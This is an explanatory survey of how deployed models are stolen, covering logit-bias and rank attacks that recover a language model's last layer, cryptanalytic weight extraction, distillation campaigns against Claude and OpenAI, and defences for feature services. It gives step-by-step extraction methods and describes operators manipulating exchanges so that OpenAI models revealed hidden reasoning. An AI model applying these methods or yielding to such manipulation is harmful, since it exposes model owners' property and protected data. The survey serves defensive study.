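The last layer of a language model resembles a head with one category for each token in the vocabulary. It computes z = Wh, where h is a hidden vector of d numbers, W is a table with v rows and d columns, and z holds the logits of the v possible next tokens. An outsider doesn't know h, so the equations above do not apply. But v is usually much larger than d. A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, so all 100,000 logits would depend on only 4,096 numbers.

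Consider a model with four tokens and a hidden size of 2. Its last layer has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), all of which are secret. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (0, 5), also secret, and an observer sees these logits:

| Token | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The column for prompt C is three times the column for A minus the column for B. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of columns A and B. The rank of the table is the largest number of columns we can choose so that none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank is 2, which is the hidden size.

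In general, if the columns of a table H are the hidden vectors for many prompts, the table of logits is Q = WH. Its rank cannot exceed d, because W has only d columns. With at least d sufficiently varied prompts, the rank equals d unless W has redundant columns.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so no column is ever an exact mixture of the others. The singular value decomposition can still be used, because it splits Q into component tables and gives the size of each. In the small example, these sizes, called singular values, are about 9.2, 7.4 and 0. With rounding errors, the last would be tiny instead of zero, so the observer would look for a sudden drop in the singular values.

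The same calculation recovers W up to an unknown invertible matrix G. In the example, columns A and B form a table with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This table is WG, where G has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). Replacing W with WG and each hidden vector h with G⁻¹h gives the same logits, so an observer cannot determine G from the logits alone. For real models, the decomposition produces a similar table, using many more prompts than the minimum to reduce the effect of rounding.

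Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested the method on six open models with known hidden sizes. For five of them the answer was right or off by one, including 8,192 for the largest, the 65-billion-weight LLaMA. For the smallest version of GPT-2 it was 11 too low, because that model in effect uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions. With the best G, the recovered table for the largest model had an average error of 0.00005, compared with about 0.02 for random weights.

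The rank shows the hidden size only if the layer produces more numbers than it receives. ResNet-50's head turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so the rank cannot exceed 1,000, and an observer learns only that there are at least as many features as the rank. The owner of a feature service should check whether the encoder ends in a linear layer that expands its input. If that layer turns 1,024 hidden values into 3,072 features, an observer can learn the number 1,024 from the features.

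### OpenAI's models

No production service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all its logits. OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and accepted a logit bias, a number the service adds to the logits of tokens the customer chooses. Customers use this to block unwanted words or keep answers in a fixed format. They can also use it to push an unlikely token into the top five and compare its log-probability with that of a token they left unchanged. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary recovers the full list of logits for one prompt, up to a constant.

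Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to attack five of its models. OpenAI confirmed that all the hidden sizes they found were correct.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
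| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted two layers, one each from ada and babbage, for a total of $16. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the hidden size of the gpt-3.5-turbo models, and they deleted all data from the attack.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta found the method independently at almost the same time. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the hidden size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty answers can only raise the estimate. Their further inference of about 7 billion active weights is weak, since it relies on most known models of that width being about that size. The guess of 4,096 is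 plausible, but OpenAI's confirmation to Carlini and colleagues doesn't settle it, because the number OpenAI confirmed is not public.

The stolen layer is a small part of the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, it would contain about 410 million weights, about 6% of a model with 7 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer, but their attack was the first to recover any exact parameters from a deployed transformer, and it required only two options in the public interface.

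Knowing the space in which a model's logits lie does reduce the number of queries that other attacks need. In the four-token example, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. An observer who knows this needs only two logits to calculate the others. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this would cut the queries needed for a full output from around 20,000 to 800, after an expensive first stage that attackers could share. Full outputs are also useful for distillation.

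Customers can use the same information to check on a provider. Even slight training changes the space a model's logits occupy, so that space can identify a particular version of the model. Finlayson and colleagues could tell which saved version of a small open model had produced a given output, even among versions from neighbouring points in the same training run. If a service's logits change but their space does not, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or some part of the model before the last layer. If the space changes too, the last layer has changed. The method can also reveal that a company is selling someone else's open model as its own, although a little fine-tuning would avoid detection.

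### How providers responded

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in ways that made the attack harder or more expensive but did not necessarily end it. The attack is about ten times cheaper when one request can use both logit bias and log-probabilities, so an owner can make it considerably more expensive by allowing only one of them per request. Hiding log-probabilities altogether is not a complete defence if logit bias remains, because an attacker can still find how much bias it takes to make one token overtake another, which equals the difference between their logits.

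Removing logit bias is more effective. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without logit bias. Carlini and colleagues warned, however, that other settings, such as unrestricted control over how the service samples its text, might also leak logits. Customers would lose a useful tool, but a list of forbidden tokens could replace part of it. Carlini and colleagues also suggest adding noise, limiting the number of queries with logit bias per prompt, and adding small random components to the model's last layer, which would make its hidden size look larger without noticeably changing the answers.

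Some customers still have good reasons to want logits, for example to use Xie and colleagues' tuning method. But some models, including the GPT-4o that Zhang and colleagues adapted, return no probabilities by default. Anyone judging a particular service needs to know whether it returns log-probabilities, for how many tokens, whether it accepts a logit bias, and whether one request can use both. These features can differ between models from the same provider, and they can change.

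### Finding the kinks in a ReLU network

The rank argument applies only to the last layer because the earlier layers are not linear. However, a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its slope changes abruptly wherever a unit switches on or off, and these changes reveal that unit's weights.

Suppose a network with two inputs computes f(x) = 2·max(0, 3x₁ − x₂ − 1) + x₂. At the point (1, 2), the expression inside the ReLU unit is exactly zero. An attacker who has found this point can take a small step ε in some direction Δ, take the same step backwards, and calculate

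[f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε.

For a linear function this is zero, so the x₂ at the end of the formula has no effect. At the kink it equals g·|w·Δ|, where w is the unit's weight vector and g depends on the layers after it. With ε = 0.1, a step in x₁ gives 6 and a step in x₂ gives 2, so the first weight is three times as large as the second in magnitude. A step in both inputs gives 4, which is 6 − 2 rather than 6 + 2, so the weights have opposite signs. The weight vector is therefore a multiple of (3, −1).

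This does not determine whether the unit switches on in the direction (3, −1) or in the opposite direction. The kink looks the same either way, since max(0, s) and max(0, −s) differ only by s, which is linear. Finding the right sign is a separate and often harder step. After that, the attacker can calculate the first layer's output and repeat the procedure on the second layer.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov introduced this layer-by-layer attack in 2020, and cryptographers have been improving it since. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) identified problems that had stopped earlier versions from recovering weights beyond the third hidden layer. Its improved method was the first to recover much deeper networks end to end in time that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the network's size. Rounding errors were still the main obstacle. According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free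 GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), earlier work reported an attack on a ReLU network with 1.2 million parameters. Given the problems with depth, that attack probably didn't recover the whole network from queries alone.

Nearly all these attacks assume the attacker knows the number and width of the layers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, showed that this isn't necessary for fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before. Their attack guesses the width of a layer and carries on as if the guess were right. If it guesses five units and there are three, the weight vectors it recovers for the next layer end in two zeros. An owner of such a network therefore gains little by keeping its architecture secret.

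### Recovery from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure slopes directly, but can work out a hidden unit's weights from the boundary between two labels. This boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where it meets the unit's switching point, so the attacker traces the boundary and measures the bends.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) used this to recover trained deep ReLU networks in full from their labels for the first time. The networks classified pictures of handwritten digits or clothes and had four or six hidden layers of only 16 units each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs made of random numbers, but we cannot infer from this how often they would agree on real pictures.

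Their main advance was a way to find the signs by reusing measurements from the earlier steps, without new queries. On a larger network, with five hidden layers of 128 units, the method got 506 of 510 signs right, but they did not recover that network from start to finish. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also reports a polynomial-time method for recovering all the signs.

Depth may still be a problem. In an earlier paper, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025), the same researchers pointed out that a unit that is almost always on produces hardly any bends. The attacker has to recover that unit's parameters to continue, but the chance of seeing it switch off falls exponentially with depth. They proposed recovering the missing weights from the next layer instead, and used that method in the 2026 attack.

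All these results depend on conditions that favour the attacker. Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker can send any real numbers as input and that the network calculates with high precision. A service that accepts only photographs, with 256 levels for each colour, doesn't allow input changes as small as the attacks need.

### A theory of copying from text

An attacker can't get slopes from a language model that returns only text, but some such models are still easy to copy in principle. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) consider an attacker who can submit any beginning of a text and receive a continuation sampled from the model. They define the model's rank using tables with a column for every possible beginning of a given length and a row for every possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of that continuation after that beginning.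 The model has rank S if the table for every length has rank at most S.

The table is too large to write down, but because it has low rank, an attacker needs only a few reference beginnings. The probabilities of what follows any other beginning are a mixture of the probabilities of what follows these. Suppose the probabilities after some text are 0.3 times those after reference A plus 0.7 times those after reference B. If the next letter is "e" with probability 0.9 after A and 0.2 after B, its probability after the text is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. Once an "e" has appeared, the weights become 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66, for A followed by "e", and 0.34 for B followed by "e". The copy then expresses both of these in terms of reference beginnings that are one letter longer, and repeats the process for the next letter.

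Small errors in the shares can grow exponentially as the text gets longer. Liu and Moitra prevent this by solving an optimisation problem at every step to correct the probabilities. They proved that the number of queries and the running time then grow only polynomially with the rank, the size of the alphabet, the length of the text and the accuracy required. The result is a functional copy that produces text with nearly the same probabilities as the original.

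This result is weak evidence that real models can be copied this way. A hidden size of 4,096 limits the rank of a transformer's next-token logits, but Liu and Moitra's rank concerns the probabilities of whole continuations, and it can be very large even when the hidden size is small. They chose low-rank models because they could prove results about them. A polynomial bound can also be far too large to be practical, and they did not try the method on a real model.

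### Why whole production transformers are still out of reach

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues listed reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks would not work on production language models. These models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't make tiny changes to the input. Many use activation functions that have no kinks. The models are also vastly larger and contain attention and other components that the attacks could not handle, and their interfaces return numbers with limited precision. The researchers saw no obvious way to get beyond the last layer.

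Attacks published in 2026 overcome some of these obstacles under laboratory conditions. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) deals with attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, but describes its setting as simplified and without immediate implications. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* deals with the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The common version it attacks has no kinks, so the method uses the function's curvature and compares the answers to an input and its negative.

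*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 3 December 2026) goes furthest towards recovering a complete block, the unit that a transformer repeats many times. A block is difficult to attack because attention and the feed-forward network are both unknown, and the attacker sees only their combined output. Zheng and colleagues start with inputs that make attention predictable. If the last token is a vector of zeros, attention weights every token equally, so its output is a plain average multiplied by one unknown matrix. Once they know that matrix, they send one-token sequences, calculate what reaches the feed-forward network, and recover that network's parameters. They then work backwards from the block's outputs to those of attention, separate attention's parallel parts, and finally adjust all the parameters together to fit the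 answers.

Recovering the largest block, which had 1,049,088 parameters, took 268,088 queries when the block calculated in 32-bit arithmetic. Each query returned 256 numbers, so the attacker received about 65 numbers per parameter. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than one part in a million. With a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, the difference was only 0.8%. All 72 attacks succeeded, so limited precision is a weaker defence than Carlini and colleagues had reason to think.

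The other obstacles remain. Zheng and colleagues knew the architecture, chose the input vectors freely instead of sending tokens, and saw the block's complete output vector. The block had random, untrained weights and no positional encoding, the signal that tells a transformer the order of its tokens. They leave recovering several connected blocks, blocks with positional encoding, and trained language models to future work. They also describe an attack that Lin and colleagues published in November 2026, which recovers several layers with positional encoding. But its targets were small synthetic models that returned the final vector for every token, and the calculations used much higher precision than any production service uses.

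No published method recovers a whole production transformer from its answers. A model with 7 billion weights is more than 6,000 times the size of Zheng and colleagues' largest block, and because its many blocks are connected, a user can't observe each block's inputs and outputs separately. An ordinary text interface also doesn't let users choose input vectors freely or see the complete output vectors.

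A feature interface is closer to what these attacks require because it returns a whole vector for each input, and image services also accept inputs that vary almost continuously. None of these attacks has recovered an encoder the size of ResNet-50, which also averages its features over the whole picture and so hides much of what its last layers compute. But an owner who offers features from a small, fully connected ReLU network, such as one that processes a few dozen measurements per patient, should assume that a determined customer may be able to calculate its weights.

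## Copying a language model's abilities from the text it writes

The attacks that recover exact parameters all depend on numerical outputs, such as features, scores or complete output vectors. An owner can withhold these and return only written answers, but a competitor can still collect the answers and train another model on them. Researchers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. The student acquires an ability, such as solving equations or repairing software, without copying the teacher's weights.

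### A small model that teaches mathematics

In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a teacher model's ability a student model can learn from different kinds of answer. They started with Qwen3-0.6B, a public language model with about 600 million weights. It solved 4.0% of the test problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions with worked solutions. They made the teacher by fine-tuning this model on 7,473 of those solutions, which raised its score to 44.6%. Every student started as the original Qwen3-0.6B.

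The teacher's lead over the public model is its private ability, the part an outsider cannot simply download. The share that a student recovers is

(student's accuracy − 4.0) / (44.6 − 4.0),

so a student that solves 24.3% of the problems has recovered half. Some students learned from the teacher's scores for its most likely next tokens (the "top K"), some from its scores for all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary, and some from 2,000 solutions that the teacher had written.

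| What the student trained on | Test accuracy | Private ability recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 4.0% | 0% |
| Wikipedia text, without the teacher | 7.4% | 8% |
| Top-K scores on mathematics questions | 8.8% | 12% |
| All scores on mathematics questions | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 solutions written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96% |
| (The teacher itself) | 44.6% | 100% |

The student trained on top-K scores recovered 12%, but a student that never saw the teacher's answers recovered 8%. The difference is 1.4 points of accuracy, or seven of the 500 test questions. The second student had trained on Wikipedia rather than mathematics, so the comparison isn't exact, but the first clearly learned very little from the top-K scores.

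The students that learned from scores saw the teacher's predictions along the wording of each question, but never saw a solution. Predictions of how a question about apples will continue teach a student little about how to work out the answer. A written solution contains every intermediate step, and the student trains on all of them. A customer who receives scores could also build up a whole solution by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the prompt and querying again. Nie and colleagues treat this as equivalent to having the model write the solution, so 56% is not an upper limit on what scores can teach. The results therefore don't show that text contains more information than a full set of scores.

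Fine-tuning raised the share of short programming tasks that the model solved from 2.0% to 29.0%. Students recovered 46% of this gain from top-K scores and 44% from all scores, solving about 14% of the tasks in both cases. Students that trained on the teacher's programs matched the teacher. Hiding the lower scores therefore protected the model's mathematical ability but not its programming ability, and students could copy both from written answers.

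### What the top scores hide

Returning only the top K scores does hide something, and Nie and colleagues worked out how much. Suppose a service returns the K highest logits, of which the lowest is τ. An observer knows only that each hidden token has a logit of τ or less. Let V be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and Z the sum of exp(z) over the visible logits z. The hidden tokens can add anything from zero to (V − K)·exp(τ) to this sum, so their combined probability lies between zero and

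U = (V − K)·exp(τ) / (Z + (V − K)·exp(τ)).

For example, an observer might see two tokens from a vocabulary of five, with exp(z) values of 8 and 2. The three hidden tokens have values of at most 2 each, so U = 6/16, or 0.375. If the hidden tokens have zero probability, the visible ones have 80% and 20%. At the other extreme, the visible ones have 50% and 12.5%, and each hidden token also has 12.5%. The observer knows that the first token is four times as likely as the second, but cannot tell where in the range between these two cases the true probabilities lie.

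U also measures how far apart the two extremes are. Their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, is 0.375. No two possibilities that fit the answer are further apart.

An attacker who must choose one estimate can limit the worst-case error by giving the hidden tokens about 15% of the probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the error in estimated probabilities, is then about 0.16 at either extreme. Any other estimate does worse at one extreme, so no method can guarantee a smaller error from this answer alone. When U is small, the smallest error an attacker can guarantee is about U/2.72.

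For the mathematics teacher, U averaged 0.91 with 20 visible tokens and was still 0.81 with 100. But these averages describe a worst case, in which more than 150,000 hidden tokens are all as likely as the last visible one. They also assume that the service returns raw logits. If it returns log-probabilities, as OpenAI's did when Carlini and colleagues attacked its models, the observer can add up the visible probabilities and calculate the hidden tokens' total probability exactly. With 20 visible tokens, that total averaged 17.6%. The observer is then uncertain only about how it is divided among the hidden tokens.

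The bound applies to one answer at a time. It doesn't cover attacks that combine many answers, such as the rank calculation, or that use a logit bias to reveal hidden tokens. Knowing which public model the teacher came from can also narrow the possibilities if fine-tuning hasn't changed it much.

The bound also doesn't limit how much ability a student can gain. Nie and colleagues trained one student on the teacher's full scores for Wikipedia text until it had closed 97% of the gap between the teacher's predictions and those of a student trained without a teacher. It solved only 10.2% of the mathematics problems. Another student, trained on top-K scores for the same kind of text, solved 15.3%, even though its predictions were further from the teacher's than those of the student trained without a teacher. The researchers suggest that it had learned the teacher's most likely token well but got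 the unlikely ones badly wrong. An owner who checks only how closely a copy's probabilities match the teacher's could therefore misjudge the copy's abilities.

### From 600 million weights to a commercial model

The experiment favours the copier more than a real campaign would. Teacher and student had the same architecture and starting weights, and the teacher's advantage was one narrow skill learned in a short round of fine-tuning. A competitor usually starts from a different, weaker model and wants many skills at once. Nie and colleagues regard their setting as close to the best case for an attacker. When they used a teacher with 1.7 billion weights and a student with 600 million, methods based on top-K scores no longer brought the student closer to the teacher's predictions than training without a teacher did. They did not measure how much ability passes between models of different sizes.

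The experiment also lacks a useful control, a student trained on 2,000 of the public solutions that the teacher learned from. That student might have done nearly as well as one trained on 2,000 of the teacher's own solutions. Someone copying a commercial model may not have this alternative, because the model's best training data are not public.

So the 96% figure doesn't give a precise estimate for a model like Claude or GPT. The finding most likely to hold at larger scale is that a model learns more from written solutions than from scores on the questions alone, since this was true for both mathematics and programming. An owner can't withhold written solutions, because customers pay for them.

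### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude in more than 16 million exchanges, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic, which develops Claude, attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax targeted programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot targeted these too, along with data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer, while DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning.

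Besides training a student to imitate good answers, the companies could have Claude write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training favours the attempts that score well. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which supplies the scores. A student trained this way learns from the teacher's judgement and may never see an answer the teacher wrote.

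Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure clues, and in some cases on reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It expressed high confidence but published no underlying records. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is good evidence that MiniMax valued Claude's answers, though it doesn't show how much they improved MiniMax's model.

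The counts are also a poor measure of that. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in a brief on distillation that a student's abilities depend partly on how many answers its developer obtains and how much computing power is available for training. The content of the answers matters too. In the mathematics experiment, 2,000 solutions were enough for one skill, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been valuable even though they made up about 1% of the total. Some of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may not have been training data, since US agencies later reported that the company also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work.

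The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which is not many for a busy programmer, so a model's owner has to look for patterns across accounts.

Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because a company that wants Claude's programming ability will collect programs and has little reason to collect refusals. But Anthropic gave no test results for the three companies' models.

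### Protected reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Providers often show customers only a summary, partly because the full reasoning is such good training material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation to obtain this hidden text, which OpenAI calls protected reasoning. The operators manipulated exchanges with the models so that the text appeared in readable form. They did not break OpenAI's encryption, enter a database, reach other customers' stored conversations or get any weights.

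OpenAI saw the first signs in early July 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI recorded 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern on 24 and 25 July. This figure is not a count of successful extractions. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation. OpenAI blamed a "core cluster" of the activity on people working for Moonshot, but offered no technical evidence for this and was unsure whether all the activity was connected.

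The Stack's *Stolen valor* describes a paper by eight researchers at seven institutions, which suggested that Moonshot may have found a way to obtain hidden reasoning from leading US models. The paper also implicated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Joachim Schaeffer, who co-wrote it, told The Stack that it would be a big deal if any laboratory could train its own models on such data.

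OpenAI later tested how much a model's hidden reasoning helps someone copy it, and published the results in *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November 2026. It trained two students from the same base model. According to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, one learned from the teacher's exact reasoning and the other from the summaries and final answers that customers normally see. The student trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. O’Shei (2026) adds in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the training material covered programming and defensive security work, and that the advantage remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

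This agrees with the mathematics experiment, where the student needed the steps of a solution. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep its models' reasoning private, but O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need them to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

### The US advisory and its dates

In February 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). The US government took up the accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

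The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They believe the Chinese government probably knew about this.

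The agencies linked several campaigns to particular products. They wrote that Moonshot had used answers from GPT-4o to train its Kimi K2 model and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also wrote that MiniMax had used Claude and Gemini models for its M2, and that StepFun had used Claude and GPT models to improve the programming ability of its Step 4. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, highlights the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data that DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

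The agencies give inconsistent dates for DeepSeek. They state that it distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they date R1's release to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4, all of which appear to have come out after R1, too late to have been used in training it. The earliest test result for GPT-5 in OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) is from August 2025, months after R1's release and later than the agencies' own mid-2025 end date.

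The agencies may have meant the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek released during 2025, or they may have merged records from several projects into one list. The error doesn't clear DeepSeek, because the list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available well before R1. But it weakens the argument about the $5.6 million. That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3, and answers from models released after it can't have added to its cost.

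Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. There was nothing to extract from that model through a query interface, so Moonshot's use of it is weak evidence of whether the company took protected abilities from the other models on the list.

### How much the Chinese models owe to distillation

NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This evidence shows how much effort the companies put into collecting answers, but the agencies would need to know what else went into the models to show that the answers contributed most to them. In a February post, Anthropic made the more moderate claim that the companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and it used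 the same post to argue for restrictions on selling them advanced chips.

Moonshot rejected the charge about Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights that it released on 17 July 2026. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, said that the leap in performance came mainly from an original architecture and that K3 was not a distilled replica of an existing model. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports his account of the new methods, which include a more efficient way of handling long texts and a training algorithm that, he said, gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as others get out of 40 trillion.

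Huang's answer leaves open the possibility that K3 had an original design and also trained on some of Claude's answers, because a better architecture helps a model learn more from any data. He spoke in July, before the agencies published their claim about Claude Fable 5. The operation that OpenAI described can't explain much of K3, because it peaked a week after the model's release, and anything the operators obtained then could only have helped a later model.

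The Chinese government also rejected the American claims about K3 and said China's AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several researchers outside China doubted the case against K3 because it lacked evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The most telling comment may be from Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, who had a strong motive to support the case against K3. He attacked the model because he thinks open-weight models reduce the return on frontier research, but according to 李 he accepted that distillation could not account for its performance.

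The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) takes distillation more seriously. It argues that Chinese developers keep the gains each time they distill a new generation of American models, and that they may soon use the resulting models to speed up their own research. This could be true even if distillation contributes only modestly to any one model.

The proportion of copied answers in a training set doesn't show how much they affected the model. Developers usually add such answers in the last stages of training, where a small amount can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as 2,000 solutions did for the mathematics student. Ten billion tokens of copied answers could therefore have a large effect, even though they would be only 0.05% of a training set of 20 trillion. The convincing test would be to train the same model with and without the American answers and compare the results, but only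 the companies have the data to do that.

If the attributions are right, some of the accused companies went to great trouble to collect examples of programming, tool use and reasoning, and their models probably got better at those things as a result. But neither the agencies nor the American companies have published the evidence needed to show that distillation is the core of the accused companies' work. Whether the collecting was unlawful doesn't depend on how useful the answers turned out to be.

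## Limiting and detecting extraction

An owner who has to return features or text can still make them less useful for copying the model, or try to identify customers who are copying it. Both approaches have drawbacks for honest customers, and attackers have bypassed several of the methods.

### Returning less information

The simplest defense is to limit the information every user can get from the model. A language model provider can restrict access to log-probabilities and logit bias. A service that returns feature vectors can shorten them, round their values, keep only the largest values or add noise.

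Shortening the feature vector that customers receive does little for security if the shorter vector still works. Google's text encoder scored almost the same with 768 features as with 2,048, so the shorter vector is probably also a good target for training a copy.

Liu and colleagues, whose StolenEncoder attack copied Clarifai's encoder, tested three other changes on encoders they had trained themselves. An honest customer used the altered features to train a classifier for traffic signs, and an attacker used them to train a copy. These are the results for an encoder that was trained on photographs of food and returns 512 features:

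| What the service returned | Honest customer's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered features | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| The 50 largest features, the rest set to zero | 69.4% | 77.1% |
| The 10 largest features, the rest set to zero | 47.4% | 61.3% |
| Features rounded to one decimal place | 70.1% | 78.7% |
| Poisoned features, each changed by at most 0.03 | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| Poisoned features, each changed by at most 0.1 | 49.5% | 42.1% |

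Rounding to one decimal place lowered the honest customer's score by almost ten points but did not lower the copy's. This is probably because the customer's classifier has to use a rounded vector for every new image, while the copy trains on thousands of rounded vectors and then produces unrounded ones. Errors that differ from image to image partly cancel out during the copy's training.

Poisoning chooses the change to each vector deliberately. The owner first trains a copy g′ of the encoder f, as a stand-in for the attacker's. For each image x, the service then looks for the change δ that maximises

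d(f(x) + δ, g′(x)) + λ d(f(x) + δ, g′(A(x))),

where d is the distance between two vectors, A(x) is an altered version of the image, and δ has to stay below a fixed size. This is the attacker's own loss, which the owner now tries to make as large as possible.

In the last row of the table, the defence cut the copy's accuracy from 78.12% to 42.07%, but it also cut the honest customer's accuracy from 79.69% to 49.49%, so the owner would have ruined the product along with the copy. *BESA* cites the drop in the copy's accuracy as evidence that such defences work. Liu and colleagues also gave the owner an unrealistic advantage by training the stand-in copy with exactly the attacker's settings.

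Poisoning looked better for an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, where a moderate amount lowered the copy's accuracy from 79.4% to 71.1% and slightly raised the honest customer's. The same amount lowered the accuracy of another encoder's copy by less than one percentage point, so an owner would need to test poisoning before relying on it.

Adding random noise to answers is easier than poisoning them. Dziedzic and colleagues found that noise reduced a copy's performance by up to 10% and an honest customer's by 1% to 2%, but their attacker did nothing to counter it. If the service draws new noise for every answer, an attacker can send the same image several times and average the answers. Averaging four answers halves the noise. The owner can prevent this by always using the same noise for the same image.

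### Repairing altered features

An attacker can also try to undo the alteration before training the copy. *BESA* describes an attacker who trains 128 encoders on public data and applies the common defences to their feature vectors, which gives a clean and an altered version of each vector. The attacker then trains one set of networks to recognise which defence a service uses and another to turn altered vectors back into clean ones.

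An attacker can easily tell when a service returns only the largest features, because the rest are zeros, and can detect rounding from the number of digits. The attacker can also repair the output, because features carry overlapping information and the remaining values help to estimate the missing ones.

The largest improvement came in a test on handwritten digits, where the service both rounded its features and added noise. The repair raised the copy's accuracy by 24.63 points, from 71.24% to 95.87%. On ordinary photographs in ten categories, the same attack against the same defence improved only from 55.20% to 60.23%. Repair also helped when the attacker had not prepared for the specific defence, though usually by less.

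*BESA* reports the accuracy of the copies but not the accuracy honest customers got, so we cannot tell whether any customer would have accepted features altered this much. However, the attack is easy to repeat, because a repair network took between four and nine hours to train and the attacker can reuse it on other services.

### Why defences for classifiers fit encoders badly

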